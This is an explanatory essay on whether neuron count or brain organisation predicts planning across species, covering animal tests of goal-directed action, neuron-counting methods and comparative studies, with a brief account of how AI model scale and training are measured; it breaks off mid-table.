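# Does brain scale predict goal-directed planning across species, and what does that imply for AI agency?

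## What planning, goal-directed action and brain scale mean, and how they are measured

Animals differ enormously in how many neurons, or nerve cells, they have, from a few hundred in some worms to hundreds of billions in an elephant. They also differ in how far ahead they seem to plan. Some neuroscientists think, roughly, that more neurons make for more planning. Others attribute the differences to how a brain's parts connect, or to the kind of life a species leads. The dispute has lasted because the evidence is hard to interpret. Species with many neurons also tend to have bigger bodies and different ancestors, and much simpler learning can produce behaviour that looks planned. A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers have built ever larger models and people disagree about whether size alone makes a model pursue goals.

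### Planning, goals and habits

Planning means that an animal or machine works out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one, using an internal model of how one situation leads to another. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes planning as a search through a decision tree. The root is the present situation, and each branch is an available action that leads to a new situation. The planner adds up what it would gain along each path and takes the best one. With three options at every step, there are nine paths after two steps and 243 after five. This rapid growth is one reason to suspect that planning far ahead requires a large brain.

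Goal-directed action overlaps with planning but is a different idea. Under Dolan and Dayan's two criteria, the action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome when it chooses. A hungry rat that presses a lever because it expects food meets both. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because reward followed the action there before, regardless of whether the animal wants the outcome now. For example, someone who sets out for the shops on a Sunday may take the turning to the office out of habit. Habits are one product of associative learning, in which stimuli and actions gain value through pairing with rewards, without a model of future events.

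Agency asks for something more lasting, a disposition to pursue goals across varied circumstances and over time, adjusting means to ends.

A creature or a machine can have one of these without another. A chess program plans, in that it runs through moves and replies before it picks one. It need not learn its model of the game from experience, since a programmer can supply the board positions and legal moves, as *Concepts as plug & play devices* notes. But the program pursues nothing once the game is over, and few people would credit it with agency. The rat at the lever has a goal and a plan one step long. A person who carefully plans a book and wants to write it, but gives up partway through, has shown planning and a goal without the consistent pursuit that long tasks need.

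Worms are harder to classify. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, reviews how the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food by turning toward some stimuli and away from others, which moves it toward stronger concentrations of a smell. It will cross a copper barrier, which it dislikes, if the food beyond smells strongly enough. When it has eaten well, the same smell often has no effect, because chemical signals of hunger act directly on its sensory neurons and change how they respond. This looks like sensitivity to what the animal currently wants, which is half of the definition of goal-directed action, but it does not require the worm to know what a turn will lead to. Nematodes, flatworms and molluscs also learn by association, so simple associative learning needs very few neurons. Whether a worm that reaches food from many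 starting points has a little agency depends on how much an agent must be able to adjust how it pursues a goal, and there is no agreed threshold.

### Two tests of goal-directed action

The standard tests grew out of an argument about rats in mazes. In the first half of the 20th century, most psychologists thought that a rat learning a maze acquired responses reinforced by reward. Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, thought it formed a map. In the experiments that Dolan and Dayan recount, rats explored a maze with no food in it, and when food later appeared, they learned their way to it faster than rats new to the maze. Reward could not have produced this advantage, because the rats had received none while exploring. But animals may have special machinery for finding their way, in which case maze results would reveal little about how they choose in general, so later researchers used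 levers instead.

In an outcome devaluation test, an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for a food, then makes the food less appealing by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The animal then gets the lever again, but pressing it now produces nothing. If the animal presses less than it would for a food that has kept its value, it must be acting on knowledge of what the lever used to produce.

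Suppose lever A gives a grape, worth 10 to the animal, and lever B gives a nut, worth 6. The animal could store a value for each lever, 10 for A and 6 for B, and forget which food each one gives. Or it could store which food each lever gives and look up that food's current value when it chooses. Now the experimenter feeds the animal grapes until a grape is worth 1.

| | Lever A (grape) | Lever B (nut) | Choice |
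|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 | 6 | A |
| Model of outcomes | 1 | 6 | B |

The stored value of lever A is out of date, and eating grapes from a bowl does not correct it, because the animal pressed no lever to get them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* gives the general rule that a learner of this sort cannot change its choices after the world changes until it has directly experienced the consequences of its old ones.

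This is also why the experimenter withholds the food. A simple rule for updating a stored value V after receiving a reward r is

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and grapes now worth 1, the value of lever A falls from 10 to 9.1 after one press, then to 8.29, and after six presses it stands at about 5.8, below the 6 of lever B. An animal with no model at all would by then have switched to the nut, and would look as though it had passed. Real animals do something similar. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that even heavily trained animals soon change their behaviour when their pressing delivers the spoiled food.

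Laboratories often run the test much as in the example, with two actions and two foods. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes animals that learn to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then feeds them one of the two until they are full. The second food matters because a full animal may respond less for any food, and only a drop specific to the devalued food counts. Experimenters can also raise an outcome's value. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty animals that learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the ones trained with sodium pressed more, though neither liquid was available. They had evidently learned during training that their drink was salty, even though the salt made no difference to them then.

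Contingency degradation leaves the food's value alone and breaks the link between action and food. The experimenter starts delivering grapes at the same rate whether or not the animal presses. What a press achieves is then

P(grape | press) − P(grape | no press) = 0,

and an animal that keeps track of causes presses less. An animal that relies on a stored value has less reason to stop, because grapes still follow its presses. A harsher version, the omission test, makes each press postpone the food.

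In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tested 27 mice with devaluation and then 26 of them with omission. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. On the main schedule, which rewarded presses at intervals averaging 30 seconds, some mice trained for two days and others were overtrained for seven. Before each devaluation test, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to either the flavour they had worked for or the other one. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally either way. In the omission test, a free drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the briefly trained mice and so drank less. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain,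 overtrained mice became sensitive to both devaluation and omission again.

One of those two groups had five more days of training than the other, but they did not differ in species or brain size. A result on these tests therefore applies to a particular action after a particular amount of practice. Ranking species by these results requires equating their training first, which is not easy to do for a mouse and a monkey.

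Passing a devaluation test shows that an animal has a model that predicts one step ahead. Measuring longer plans requires other methods. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) built a maze of 36 towers with removable walkways between them. On each trial a randomly chosen tower lit up, and a mouse that reached it got water. The researchers picked layouts in which the shortest route often began by leading away from the goal, so that heading straight for the light would fail. Over 59,651 journeys the mice strongly favoured the shortest path. They are unlikely to have memorised the best turning for every combination of place and goal, because 36 towers give 1,260 combinations and the mice chose well from the first day on the last layout.

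### How the tests mislead

Failing a test of goal-directed action does not prove that an animal has acted from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may fail because it is confused, has forgotten what the lever does, or cannot combine what it knows with what it wants. Calling every such failure a habit defines habit only as the absence of detected goal-directed action.

Recent work shows how easily researchers can mistake people who still want a devalued outcome for people acting from habit. Two earlier research teams had fed volunteers a snack until they were full, found that most of them kept pressing the key for it, and concluded that habits had formed within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money,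 so that the devalued outcome cost the participant something. Most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three, and those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the team reanalysed the two earlier datasets, apparent habit there also went with weak devaluation. Researchers can make the same mistake when they test whether a lizard still wants a food. The other test has trouble with people too, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

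Researchers can also mistake other behaviour for planning, and this error is at least as important when comparing species. Pereira and colleagues list several strategies that can look like planning, including repeating whatever the animal did last time and learning a habitual response to each of a few task arrangements. The same concern applies to more striking demonstrations, such as birds or apes saving a tool for later use.

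### Measuring the scale of a brain

The simplest measure of a brain is its absolute size, in volume or mass. Biologists rarely use it alone, because larger animals have larger brains without being reliably cleverer. Most comparative studies have instead used brain size relative to body size, on the assumption that a brain larger than the body requires has spare neurons. Researchers plot brain mass against body mass for many species on logarithmic scales, fit a line, and record how far each species lies above or below it.

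Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, argue that neither absolute nor relative brain size reliably indicates how many neurons an animal has. Relative size can rise merely because a lineage's bodies shrank, and brains of equal mass can hold very different numbers of neurons. They compiled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds have brains about six times as heavy as expected for a reptile of the same body mass, but about 21 times as many neurons, because their neurons are more tightly packed. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird.

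Even a total neuron count can mislead, because many of the neurons may be in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in coordinating movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the usual human figure, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. Many researchers therefore prefer to count neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex in mammals.

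The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two species. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the brown bear's cortex weighed 222 grams and the dog's 65 grams. The bear also had four times as many neurons overall. But the dog had 528 million neurons in its cortex, while the bear had 251 million, about the same as a cat. If planning depends on brain size, the bear should plan better than the dog, but if it depends on the number of cortical neurons, the dog should plan better.

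Most of these counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. The researcher cuts the brain into parts and grinds each part in detergent until the cell membranes break up and only the nuclei remain. The researcher then shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stains them with a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, counts those in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scales the count up to the full volume. An antibody that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells were neurons. If a 100-millilitre suspension holds 2 million nuclei per millilitre, the tissue had 200 million cells, and if 300 of 500 nuclei carry the antibody, 120 million were neurons. The method relies on each cell having one nucleus, and it misses a few kinds of neuron that lack the protein.

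Its main alternative, stereology, counts cells in a sample of thin slices and scales up by volume. The two methods can give very different counts. Stereology had produced an estimate of 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, not far below the 16 billion usually quoted for humans. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half a minke whale's brain and estimated 3.2 billion. They attribute the older figure to too few samples. Their estimate comes from one whale, but it is consistent with results from the same method in the whale's hoofed relatives.

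The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the widely quoted figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to four men's brains, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion.

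The smallest brains allow something better than an estimate. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced every neuron in the brain of one female fruit fly through electron microscope images, along with the connections between them. (The nematode has about 300 neurons in all.)

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex (mammals only) | Source |
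|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | – | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Nile crocodile | 83 million | – | Kverková and colleagues |
| Goldcrest | 164 million | – | Kverková and colleagues |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 528 million | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
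| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Human | 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | 16 billion | Goriely; Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |

An error of a quarter hardly matters when comparing a fly with a cat, but it matters a good deal when comparing a dog with a striped hyena. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues estimated that dogs have 528 million cortical neurons and striped hyenas 495 million, based on two dogs and one hyena.

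### Measuring the scale of an AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a network of simple computing units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects another. Its training data is the text it learns from, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Parameters, data and compute usually grow together, but a developer can also use the same compute to train a smaller model on more text. A claim that bigger models plan better therefore needs to specify whether "bigger" refers to parameters, data or compute.

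Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training program then shifts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the penalty from 1.39 to 0.69. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage plausibly. The procedure doesn't reward the model for getting anything done, but the text is full of people making plans and carrying them out, and predicting it well may require some grasp of where a plan is heading.

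Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a person or an automatic check scores the attempt. Training then strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. This uses the same theory that Dolan and Dayan apply to animals, with states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. A network trained on rewards is not limited to habits. Reward shapes its parameters, but when the finished network runs, it may either produce a stored response or search through consequences. In the lever experiment, both groups of mice were trained with rewards, but only one group formed a habit.

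A model's parameter count is a poor match for the human brain's 86 billion neurons, though people often compare the two, because a parameter belongs to a connection. If each of 1,000 units feeds each of 1,000 others, the network has 2,000 units and a million connection parameters. The closest equivalent in a brain is a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. The fly brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped has 54.5 million synapses, about 390 for every neuron, so counting synapses instead of neurons makes the fly's "size" several hundred times larger. Even a synapse is not much like a parameter, because synapses are noisy and change strength during an animal's life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Neurons also vary widely in how many inputs they receive, from a handful for a granule cell in the cerebellum to many thousands for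 a nearby Purkinje cell. No conversion between neurons and parameters would therefore let us rank a language model among animals by brain size. Researchers can ask whether planning rises with neuron count among animals, and whether it rises with parameters, data or compute among models, but the two questions need separate evidence.

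## The view that more neurons bring more planning

Humans appear to plan further ahead than any other animal, but they do not have the largest brains. A minke whale's brain weighs 2.7 kilograms, nearly twice as much as a person's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel explains this by arguing that an animal's mental abilities depend most directly on how many neurons it has in its cerebral cortex, and that humans have more of these than any other species. Her claim covers cognition in general, including planning.

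### A scaled-up primate brain

She argues that humans reached that number because they are primates. In other mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, packed less densely. Primate neurons stay much the same size as the cortex grows. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a team that includes Herculano-Houzel, find that cortical mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.58 in non-primates but only 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 38 times as heavy in a non-primate and about 12 times as heavy in a primate.

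A large primate brain therefore has many more cortical neurons than a similarly heavy brain in many other mammals. Under the team's equation for whales and hoofed animals, a brain of 1.5 kilograms, about the weight of a human brain, would have roughly 2 billion cortical neurons. Humans are usually estimated to have 16 billion, twice as many as a gorilla or an orangutan. The team expects about the same number in any primate with a cortex as heavy as ours, which is why Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. If she is right, nobody needs to look for a special human circuit that makes long plans possible. But the count alone does not explain why more ordinary neurons should help with planning.

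### From more neurons to more held in mind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose one mechanism in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They trace human intelligence to information capacity, which is how much information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. Many psychologists instead trace it to a single special ability, such as grammar or reading other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi tie information capacity to the number and density of neurons in the cortex. The number depends on how many dividing cells an embryo has and how long those cells keep producing neurons, and they do so for longer in humans than in other primates. Evolution could therefore have raised human capacity just by extending the period of neuron production.

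The central step in Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument is that a small increase in capacity can make a new kind of thought possible. Take a learner that sees the sequence ABAB. If it can hold all four letters in memory, it can replace them with a rule, "repeat AB", and use the rule to predict what comes next. If it can hold only three, it sees ABA, and no rule is shorter than the letters, so it can only memorise them. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For sequences shorter than four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence. The exact threshold must depend on which operations the model starts with, but any such learner will have one.

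Cantlon and Piantadosi find the same pattern in the theory of computation. Suppose a program must check that a row of opening brackets is followed by exactly as many closing ones. It has to count, so longer rows take more memory. A computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can't do this for rows of every length, and can recognise only patterns that need no open-ended counting. More memory enlarges the set of problems a computer can solve, whereas a change of layout, such as adding a second tape to write on, often does not. These proofs apply to idealised machines. Experiments on whether animals can learn patterns of the bracket kind have had mixed results, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, partly because an animal can often succeed with a simpler strategy.

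Species differ on simple tests of learning and memory. In one, subjects must pick the odd one out of three objects. Children aged three to five took about 200 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees about 2,200 and monkeys about 3,500, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In the game of turning over cards to find matching pairs, people kept track of 12 cards, while chimpanzees and macaques kept track of fewer than four. A bonobo raised with a keyboard of symbols could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, but had trouble when asked to hand over two foods at once.

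Some results fit this view less well. After a year of practice, chimpanzees recalled the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, and fell behind only with six (65% correct against 80%). People also have language, and Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that a word such as "aunt" combines several relations into one item, so learning a language itself adds to capacity. Some of the human lead may therefore come from having words, and comparing people with apes cannot separate that effect from any direct effect of extra neurons.

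The argument is about learning rules, but it extends to planning, since a planner has to keep several steps and their outcomes in mind. A planner that works through the possible paths one at a time needs to remember only the current path and the best one so far, so the memory it needs grows slowly as plans get longer. The time it needs grows much faster, because with three options at each step, every further step triples the number of paths. If a brain with twice as many neurons could examine twice as many paths in the same time, it would gain less than one step. So if more neurons make for much longer plans, they must do so mostly by letting the animal plan in larger units, such as "go to the river" instead of a hundred separate paces. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe this kind of compression, and it would explain why they expect a difference in quantity to become a difference in kind. They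 see a parallel in AI, where some models do better than chance at certain tasks only once they have billions of parameters.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from neurons to capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is hard to measure directly and that the result varies with the task. They also switch between the number of neurons and their density, which are different measures. As Kverková and colleagues note, density falls predictably as brains get larger, so density alone is a poor guide to what a brain can do.

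### Self-control in 36 species

The largest experiment that bears on this view is *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014). The researchers gave two self-control tasks to 567 animals from 36 species (23 primates, six other mammals and seven birds). The tasks test whether an animal can withhold an immediate, ineffective response in order to get food.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food straight in front of it. The animal fails if it touches the front of the tube. Each animal had ten trials. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it searches under A again. Each animal had one trial, with three containers.

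MacLean's team used phylogenetic regression, a statistical method that compares species while accounting for similarities due to shared descent. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across all the species. Among primates it predicted scores, but less strongly than absolute volume. Primates with more varied diets also did better, while social group size made little difference.

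The correlation with brain size depends heavily on monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyzes these data and reports a clear correlation among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but none detectable among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only animals to beat chance on the A-not-B task. That comparison included only three species of birds and one of rodents, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence about birds or rodents in general.

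Ravens posed a more direct challenge. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws on the cylinder task, following MacLean's procedure. The table combines its results with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
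|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, and a gorilla's is 94 times as large as a jackdaw's. Brain volume therefore cannot explain success on this task across both birds and mammals. Among the ten bird species with scores, however, it did predict success, and did so better than relative brain size. Kabadayi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the number of neurons might account for both findings, because birds might fit more neurons into the same space. The researchers did not have the neuron counts to check this at the time.

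Later neuron counts partly support this view. The rook, a close relative of the raven, has 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, far more than its size would suggest. But a gorilla has about 8 billion in its cortex alone, so animals that do about equally well still differ at least fivefold in neuron count. The task may be too easy to separate them, since neither a raven nor a chimpanzee can score above 100%. Across primates and birds, scores tend to rise with the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium, but the comparison that found this did not rule out shared ancestry as the cause.

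Cats are harder to reconcile with this view. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that they match the best performers on the cylinder task, although a cat has only about a thirtieth as many cortical neurons as a gorilla. The paper attributes differences in performance to the size of the apparatus rather than the size of the brain. Parrots raise a similar doubt, because they are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether their poor results on the cylinder task reflect a weakness in the birds or a flaw in the task.

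Some failures may have nothing to do with self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, as if they were still learning what a transparent surface is. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had been exposed to transparent objects since they were young. In the A-not-B task, MacLean's team apparently counted a search under the middle container as a failure of self-control, although no animal had ever found food there or formed a habit of looking there. New Caledonian crows also do better on that task after they have practised following a human hand.

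Even a perfect score would not demonstrate most of what planning involves. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that the two tasks do not support conclusions about the evolution of self-control. Researchers usually reserve that term for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. The cylinder task offers no such choice and only requires the animal to avoid a useless movement. The animal also doesn't need to work out consequences several steps ahead. If it had formed a strong habit of reaching in from the side during the trials with the opaque tube, it could pass without predicting anything. A planner probably needs some ability to hold back its first impulse, so persistent failure might count against planning, but success is only weak evidence for it.

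### Small brains with many neurons

Birds are important to the neuron view because brain size is a poor guide to how many neurons they have. Extra weight makes flight harder, which probably favoured small, tightly packed neurons. Kverková and colleagues, whose counts for 251 species showed that birds have far more neurons than other reptiles, also used statistical models to find where on the evolutionary tree the relation between brain mass and neuron number had shifted. They found only four major increases in neuron number relative to brain mass in more than 300 million years. These came with the first birds, the first mammals, the monkeys and apes, and the core land birds, a group that includes songbirds, parrots, owls, hawks and falcons. Reptiles other than birds showed no such increase.

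Monkeys and apes evolved the same relation between brain mass and neuron number as the core land birds, although the two groups' last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago. Kverková and colleagues regard the four increases as steps towards intelligence. They suggest that warm-bloodedness made the first two sustainable. Neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, but they take a smaller share of the total in an animal that already uses energy to keep warm than in a lizard. The naked mole-rat, a mammal that barely controls its temperature, fits this idea, as the neurons in its forebrain are about as sparse as a reptile's.

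The animals best known for clever behaviour, such as apes, crows and parrots, belong to the groups where neurons multiplied. But there were only four independent increases, and much else changed in the same lineages. How the neurons are connected may matter too, and bird brains are wired differently from mammal brains. The core land birds also include many species that nobody considers unusually clever.

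Comparisons among birds can draw on many more species. Researchers searched 204 ornithology journals from 1960 to 2020 and collected more than 4,400 reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique in the wild. They compared these reports with neuron counts for 99 species. Species with more neurons innovated more, and the link was stronger for neurons in the pallium than for those in the brainstem, which has less to do with cognition. The link held after the researchers controlled for shared ancestry, body mass, and how much ornithologists had studied each species. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, which suggests that the number of neurons matters and that dense packing is only a way to fit them in.

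This is better evidence than the cylinder task in one respect, because it concerns what animals do when nobody has set them a problem, but it is still not evidence of planning. A gull that tries a new food may have foreseen that it would be edible, or it may have been bold and hungry and discovered this by chance. Species with more neurons might innovate more because they learn faster from such chance discoveries.

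### Two monkeys and two parrots

If neuron number matters most, a bird and a monkey with equally many neurons should be about equally clever. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to test this in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). It compared two pairs of animals with similar numbers of neurons in the whole brain to see whether very different brain designs could produce similar abilities.

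| | Monkey | Parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |
| More neurons | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion |

The investigator gathered published observations of these animals and their close relatives in the wild, and wrote summaries that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Eighty-three people rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed. Six were a hand-picked panel that included several AI researchers, and 77 were online workers who had shown that they understood the task. The online group rated tool use, social life, care of young, and navigation and shelter choice, and judged how much each revealed about intelligence.

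Overall, the raters scored the two animals with more neurons, the squirrel monkey and the macaw, higher than the other two and did not consistently favour birds or monkeys, as the neuron view predicts. But nearly all of the gap came from tool use, where those two led by more than three and a half points on what appears to have been a ten-point scale. Both monkeys outscored both parrots on navigation and choosing shelter, and the three animals rated on care of young scored the same.

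The lead in tool use is weakly supported because it depends on a lack of reports. The investigator found no accounts of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, and took this as evidence that they don't. But grey parrots can use tools in captivity. Both animals are warier of unfamiliar objects than the other two, and researchers have studied them less in the wild than squirrel monkeys.

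Four animals are too few to settle the question, even with perfect ratings, because a random ranking would put the two with more neurons in the top two places one time in six. AI Impacts calls the support weak, and it had no independent measure of these animals' intelligence to check the method against. The raters were also judging cognitive complexity in general rather than planning specifically. Using a tool may involve planning, but some simple animals use tools in a fixed way that requires no learning.

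### Elephants and whales

One objection to the neuron view is that an African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human but shows nothing like three times the foresight. Defenders answer that nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. It has 45 neurons there for every one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. Its cortex has only about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as a human's. Cantlon and Piantadosi list elephants among the animals with the strongest self-control, but the elephants in MacLean's study did badly. That poor performance fits a view based on cortical neurons better than one based on brain size.

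The case for leaving out cerebellar neurons is that most are tiny and use about a tenth as much energy as neurons in the cortex. But growing evidence suggests that the cerebellum contributes to thinking as well as to movement. Leaving it out also weakens some of the evidence for the neuron view. Kverková and colleagues compared birds and mammals with reptiles of the same body mass and found the largest increases in neuron number in the cerebellum, about 45-fold in birds and 69-fold in mammals. In the telencephalon, the part of the brain that contains the pallium, the increases were 17-fold in birds and ninefold in mammals. Anyone who discounts the elephant's cerebellum also has to discount most of that growth. The remaining increase is still large, and the cortical version of the claim rests on it.

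Whales once looked like a more serious problem for this view, because their extra neurons appeared to be in the cortex itself. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex (the main part of the cortex), more than any mammal studied before it, including humans. If that is correct, either pilot whales have mental abilities that nobody has noticed, or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to mental ability.

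Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cast doubt on such figures when they counted only a quarter as many neurons in the minke whale's cortex as an older study had estimated. The older study had looked at 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza's team calculates that this is less than one neuron for each small area examined, too few for a reliable total. For the new count, the team divided one half of the cortex into 148 blocks and processed them all. The two studies were much closer on the cortex's non-neuronal cells, with 98 billion in the older one and 133 billion in the newer, which also included blood-vessel cells. Non-neuronal cells far outnumber neurons in the cortex, so a sparse sample would still have caught plenty of them. The new count also matched the team's earlier prediction, based on hoofed animals, that whale cortices should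 have only a few billion neurons.

Nobody has yet recounted a pilot whale in this way. The team's single minke was a filter-feeding whale, while pilot whales are toothed whales, whose cortex other researchers have found to be much more densely packed in the layers they sampled. Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the new count, also has a theory at stake, as the paper makes clear. The theory predicts about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale, so a proper count should show whether the objection stands. For the killer whale, whose brain weighs more than 6 kilograms, it predicts about 5 billion, level with the elephant and below the great apes.

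## The view that brain organisation matters more than neuron number

Some neuroscientists would reject Herculano-Houzel's theory even if a recount of the pilot whale's neurons supported it, because they think a neuron count is the wrong kind of explanation. In their view, a brain's abilities depend mainly on which circuits it has, and extra neurons often improve an old ability without adding a new one.

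### What extra neurons buy

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, point out that insects manage varied movements, elaborate societies and some clever learning with very small brains. Some of a large brain's bulk brings no extra ability, because large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons. Large brains also contain many more copies of the same circuits, which make the senses more precise, add detail to perception, let the brain process more things at once and enlarge its memory.

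Suppose a circuit in a monkey's brain judges the distance to a branch with a typical error of 10 centimetres. A brain with 100 copies of that circuit can average their estimates. If their errors are independent, the typical error falls to 1 centimetre, because averaging n estimates divides it by √n. The monkey will miss fewer branches, but none of the copies works out where it could go next after landing, which it must know in order to plan. For this reason, Chittka and Niven doubt that growth alone produces new kinds of behaviour. They suspect that the brain's division into modules, and the connections among them, matter more.

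Supporters of the neuron view have a good reply to part of this. Cantlon and Piantadosi think extra memory is what turns a learner that can only memorise into one that finds rules, so more storage might produce a new ability. But their simulated learner already had a procedure for finding rules, and the extra memory only gave it enough letters to work on. An animal without that procedure would just remember longer lists. Whether extra memory would let animals with small brains plan therefore depends largely on whether they already have the circuits that planning needs.

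In *The relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number*, Barron and Mourmourakis (2023) point out that correlations between neuron number and mental ability are very noisy and get weaker as researchers compare more varied groups of animals. If neuron number largely determined mental ability, one might expect the correlations to get stronger, since a wider range of species brings a much wider range of neuron counts. Barron and Mourmourakis recommend building models of neural networks instead. In such models, adding a layer, adding a pathway and rewiring existing connections have different effects, so the effect of extra neurons depends on where they are added.

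*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about how much anyone can infer about the minds of extinct animals, reports that both sides consider the correlation too noisy for inferring behaviour from neuron counts. The weakening of the correlation is harder to interpret. Bees and apes can't take the same tests, and poor measurement also weakens correlations, so the tests may explain some of the weakening.

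### Loops in the brain

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) try to specify which differences in organisation matter. They sort nervous systems into five types by how signals travel through them.

| Type | Examples | How signals travel | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish | Locally, without a brain | Simple learning |
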